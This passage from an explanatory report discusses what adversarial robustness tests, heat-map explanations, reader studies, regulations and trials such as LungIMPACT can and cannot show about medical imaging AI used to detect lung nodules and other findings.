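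The adversarial check needs no new patients, and the tester doesn't have to guess what might go wrong, because the search considers every combination of small pixel changes. None of the other tests would have revealed that the ordinary tissue network, which was 93.6% accurate at an unseen hospital, could be wrong on almost every image after a change of 2/255. But because the search is so broad, it also finds many weaknesses that no scanner or patient will ever trigger, and it doesn't show which ones these are.

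## What the results can support in a clinical decision

A developer choosing between networks can learn a lot from an adversarial check. A hospital or regulator deciding whether a product goes into use can learn something from it, mainly about security and the manufacturer's claims. A doctor deciding whether to believe a classifier's answer about one patient learns very little unless someone has run the check on that patient's film.

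### Choosing between networks

The developer has each candidate network's weights, so she can run strong attacks on all of them using the same films. If two networks are about equally accurate on films from several hospitals, it makes sense to choose the one whose answers take larger changes to reverse, as long as the search for those changes was thorough and covered a range of budgets. If the changes cluster around a marker in the corner of the film, she can also cover the marker to see whether the score moves, and correct the training data if it does.

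The choice is harder when stability costs accuracy. In the tissue experiment by Alhamoud and colleagues, the ordinary network classified 93.6% of unaltered images from a new hospital correctly, but only 0.1% under AutoAttack. The network trained on PGD examples scored 91.4% and 61.0%. If a share *q* of the images arrive with an optimised perturbation, the two networks are equally accurate when

93.6(1 − q) + 0.1q = 91.4(1 − q) + 61.0q

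which gives a *q* of about 3.5%. Below that, the ordinary network makes fewer errors. Nobody optimises the noise in routine images, so on these figures alone the developer should keep the ordinary network, although the 2.2-point difference on unaltered images could be chance. She might still prefer the other one if she expects blurred or noisy images, since adversarial training often helps with those. But then she should test both networks on blurred and noisy images, which answers her question directly.

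### Accepting or rejecting one answer

A network's overall robustness score is almost no help in interpreting a particular patient's radiograph, because a classifier can be right or wrong about that patient whether it is very stable or fragile. When the classifier flags a nodule, the doctor needs to know the probability that the nodule is real.

A measurement on the doctor's own film would be more useful. When Joel and colleagues set aside the 20% of CT nodules whose classification was easiest to reverse, the network was right on about 52% of them and 81% of the rest. With only two possible answers, benign or malignant, 52% is close to chance, so a doctor warned that a nodule was in the easily reversed group should probably disregard the network. She would need evidence from patients like her own before relying on those percentages.

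Diagnostic software is more likely to show a clinician a box or a heat map than a measure of stability. Researchers disagree about whether that should affect the clinician's decision.

### The dispute over explanation and trust

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. A heat map shows where the network supposedly found its evidence, but not which feature there it used. A highlighted patch of lung may contain an opacity, part of the heart's border and a texture left by the X-ray machine. The doctor has to guess which of these mattered, and will tend to choose the one that makes medical sense. The three prefer careful validation, on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere, because it directly measures whether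 the program works.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) uses a similar argument to caution against requiring explanations for AI devices in regulation. Many of the devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared use networks nobody can interpret, so regulators who required an explanation would have to accept a second model, built afterwards, that approximates the first.

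Scientific American's *The Question Medical AI Can't Answer* takes the opposing view, that the reason for a decision is itself crucial information. The best argument for this view is that validation measures average performance, so a classifier that relies on a shortcut will pass if the shortcut works at both the developer's hospital and the test hospital. A doctor who sees a heat map centred on a side marker has a reason to reject the classifier's answer for that image, whatever its average accuracy.

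Ghassemi accepts part of this. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report of one of her talks, says that explanations should be used to audit and monitor AI systems and to catch their flaws and biases. An auditor can look through thousands of maps, notice a pattern and test it by editing films, whereas a doctor has one map and little time. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about doctors' use of explanations.

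The technical tests support Ghassemi on that point, since a small perturbation can reverse a classifier's answer while leaving its saliency map almost unchanged. In the hand X-ray experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, maps highlighted the hospital tag even when the network ignored it, so an auditor who relied only on the maps would sometimes wrongly conclude that the network used the tag.

These results do not show what happens when doctors see explanations. Ghassemi expects explanations to cause problems, according to the University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes*. Reader studies can test this if they include cases where the AI is wrong.

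### What explanations do to readers

In a randomised online experiment in 2022, 220 physicians in the United States each read eight chest radiographs with advice from what they believed was an AI program. The advice was wrong in about a quarter of the cases. Some physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the advice, and others saw a typical radiograph of the suggested disease next to the patient's. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses.

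| | Box on the film | Typical example film |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes were clearly better than the example films when the advice was correct, by 7.5 points. When it was wrong, they were 2.5 points worse, a difference small enough to be chance, though the experiment had too few such cases to rule out a real one. If both differences are taken at face value, the boxes would be better on average for any program that is right more than a quarter of the time. This supports choosing boxes over example films, but the experiment can't show whether boxes are better than no explanation, because no group received the advice alone.

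The physicians also accepted the advice faster when they saw boxes, whether or not it was right. The boxes increased their trust in general but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

One patient had a rib fracture. Of the 58 physicians who received the wrong advice, "pulmonary nodule", only 8 reached the correct diagnosis. The film was hard to read, since only 87 of 161 physicians diagnosed it correctly even with correct advice. Three radiologists had prepared all the explanations by hand to imitate a good AI program, so the results show how doctors react to a well-placed box, whereas a real heat map could be much coarser.

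Wrong AI advice greatly reduces readers' accuracy even when it comes without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked less at the cancers. An explanation would be a safeguard only if it made readers less likely to follow wrong advice.

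In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI had misclassified. Two of these found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The reviewers rated about 60% of the 51 studies as at high risk of bias, often because fewer than ten clinicians took part.

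In the larger studies in the review, heat maps did little to improve diagnostic accuracy. Thirty-five neurosurgeons diagnosed 82.5% of brain MRI cases correctly on their own, 87.7% with an AI's answer, and 88.5% with both the answer and a SmoothGrad map. The last gain was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes they made because of the maps were wrong. In a real emergency department, 45 physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps for COVID-19 chest films and did not change their diagnoses. In another experiment the review mentions, with 92 radiologists, heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without added numerical details. The review left this experiment out of its main analysis because people had designed the explanations by hand.

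In a 2026 mammography study, by contrast, radiologists followed altered AI advice less often when they also saw Grad-CAM maps. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times: alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus the maps. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the altered advice came before the radiologists' own reading, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without maps and 17.8% with them. When it came after a first reading, they followed it in 33.9% and 17.2%.

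That is the strongest evidence here that heat maps can protect readers, but the benefit may be smaller than it appears. The readings with maps came last, so some of the improvement may reflect practice, despite gaps of at least a month between sessions. The maps may also have been unusually helpful. As far as the report indicates, the researchers altered the recommendations but not the maps, so a reader may have seen wrong advice beside a map from the network's original and often correct analysis. When a network makes its own mistake, the map comes from the same mistaken calculation and may make the mistake more convincing.

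Explanations can help specialists as well. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists had an average balanced accuracy of 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment on chest films by Susanne Gaube and colleagues. Annotations significantly helped internal and emergency medicine physicians but not radiologists, though the radiologists became more confident.

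Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations that show examples, such as counterfactual images, because readers have to compare alternatives. They may be right, but the best study they cite tested 118 non-experts, and example films did worse than boxes in the experiment with 220 physicians. A counterfactual version of the patient's own film may work better than a typical film of someone else. Written explanations have the same weakness as boxes. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a 2026 chest-imaging study in which good rationales from a language model made readers more likely to follow correct advice but could also lead them to over-rely on wrong advice.

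The evidence so far favours Ghassemi's position where the doctor's decision is concerned. Explanations sometimes make doctors more accurate, mostly when the advice is already right. Their effect when the advice is wrong varies too much between studies for a hospital to rely on them as protection against it.

### Deciding whether a product goes into use

A hospital mainly needs to know how often the software will be wrong on its own patients and how its staff will use the output, and an adversarial test measures neither. The test therefore doesn't justify rejecting a product that does poorly on it but performs well on local films, or buying a product because it does well. A classifier can be extremely stable under adversarial changes even if it relies on a hospital's marker on the film instead of the nodule.

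Adversarial examples can help answer the narrower questions of whether the images need protection from tampering and whether the manufacturer's claims about explanations are true. If tiny changes can reverse the software's answers, the hospital has to protect the images on their way from the archive to the software, particularly if they pass through a company's cloud service. A manufacturer may also claim that its heat map lets doctors catch the network's errors. A single well-documented set of examples in which the answer reverses while the map stays the same is enough to show that doctors cannot rely on the map for that purpose.

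Hospitals rarely have the network's weights, so they can usually run only black-box attacks, which are a weak test of stability. They would do better to ask the manufacturer for white-box results on the exact version they are buying.

### What regulators ask for

The US FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) makes recommendations for the whole life of AI-enabled devices, including what a company should put in a marketing submission. The FDA published it as a draft in January 2025 and still labelled it "Not for implementation" in July 2026. Its recommendations are non-binding, so it doesn't require adversarial testing or any other test.

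The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, a final guidance document whose current version dates from August 2025, covers updates that a manufacturer plans and describes in advance. Such updates matter for adversarial results because a robustness figure applies only to the weights that were tested. If the manufacturer retrains the network in an update, it has to run the attacks again.

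Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take technical measures against threats that include adversarial examples. The article doesn't prescribe an adversarial test, a maximum perturbation size or a pass mark.

The article treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity problem, something an outsider might do to the system. A manufacturer could therefore argue that it has met the duty partly by controlling who can alter the images, even if the classifier remains fragile. The article will probably lead to more testing, because it would be hard to show that a system resists such inputs without trying some. But the purpose of that testing would be to show that an attack fails, and it would not have to examine what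 evidence the diagnosis depends on.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the new date. The Act's requirements will apply to medical devices directly, according to Team-NB, the association of the bodies that certify medical devices in Europe. Legislators considered moving the devices to a different part of the Act, which would have applied the requirements through device law, but decided against it. Manufacturers will have to comply with both the Act and device law.

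### How health services evaluate nodule software

Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) report LungIMPACT, the largest recent trial of chest X-ray software, in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. They note that NICE, which assesses health technology for England, had found too little evidence to recommend any such product and had named LungIMPACT as the only study that might answer the important clinical questions.

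The trial included 93,326 chest films that general practitioners had requested at five English hospital trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. qXR, a commercial program from Qure.ai, analysed every film, and the person writing the report could see its marks. On randomly chosen days, the program also moved suspicious films to the front of the queue.

| Median time from the chest X-ray | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
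|---|---|---|
| To the written report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To CT | 53 days | 53 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |

Reports came sooner, but patients did not get a CT scan or a diagnosis significantly sooner. The researchers think the hospitals lacked the capacity to act on the faster reports. Because the program's marks were available in both groups, the trial doesn't show whether the software improves diagnosis compared with no software.

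The program and the written report disagreed on at least one finding in 30.3% of films, and experienced readers reviewed most of these. Among the disputed films, the program's sensitivity for nodules was 79% and its specificity 78%. Both figures exclude about 65,000 films on which the program and the report agreed, and would probably be higher if those films were included.

Reviewers rejected 5,783 of the program's nodule alarms and confirmed 1,306. But doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 150 of the rejected cases, or 2.6%, compared with 0.7% of cases where both the reviewers and the program found no nodule. Some of the rejected alarms may have marked cancers that the reviewers could not see. The cancer may also have been elsewhere on the film, or the patients may have been at higher risk for other reasons. A reviewer's reading of the same film is therefore an imperfect standard for judging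 the software.

Across all 558 lung cancers in the trial, the program flagged any abnormality on the film in 503 cases, and the written report recorded one in 472. In 53 cases only the program flagged an abnormality, and those patients waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both the program and the report identified one. The software can help such patients only if readers accept its advice, so the risk here is that readers reject correct advice rather than follow wrong advice.

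Hospitals can also run software in shadow mode, in which it analyses real films but nobody uses its answers. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes a shadow-mode evaluation of another product, Annalise Enterprise CXR, at seven trusts in Greater Manchester. The researchers used the evaluation to choose which of the program's 124 findings should mark a film as urgent. Their preferred setting had a sensitivity of 95.87% for lung cancer and an estimated specificity of 79.11%. They calculated the sensitivity only from patients whose cancer had caused a visible abnormality on the film, so it excludes the hardest cases.

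The study also reports that 99.95% of films without an urgent flag came from patients without lung cancer. When few patients have cancer, this figure can be nearly that high even if the program detects nothing. If 6 films in 1,000 belong to patients with cancer, roughly the rate in LungIMPACT, a program that flagged no films would score 99.4%. At the same rate, the preferred setting would flag about 213 films per 1,000 to find nearly all 6 cancers.

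LungIMPACT's primary and secondary outcomes do not include adversarial tests, and the main results from Greater Manchester are ordinary measures of accuracy. An adversarial check could not have predicted LungIMPACT's central result, because even a perfectly stable program would have sent patients into the same queue for CT. An adversarial check could be more useful for the 343 films on which reviewers found a nodule that the program had missed. A search like the one by Liu and colleagues, which looked for realistic nodules that a CT detector misses, could suggest which kinds of nodule the program tends to miss, and the hospitals could compare those kinds with their own missed cases.
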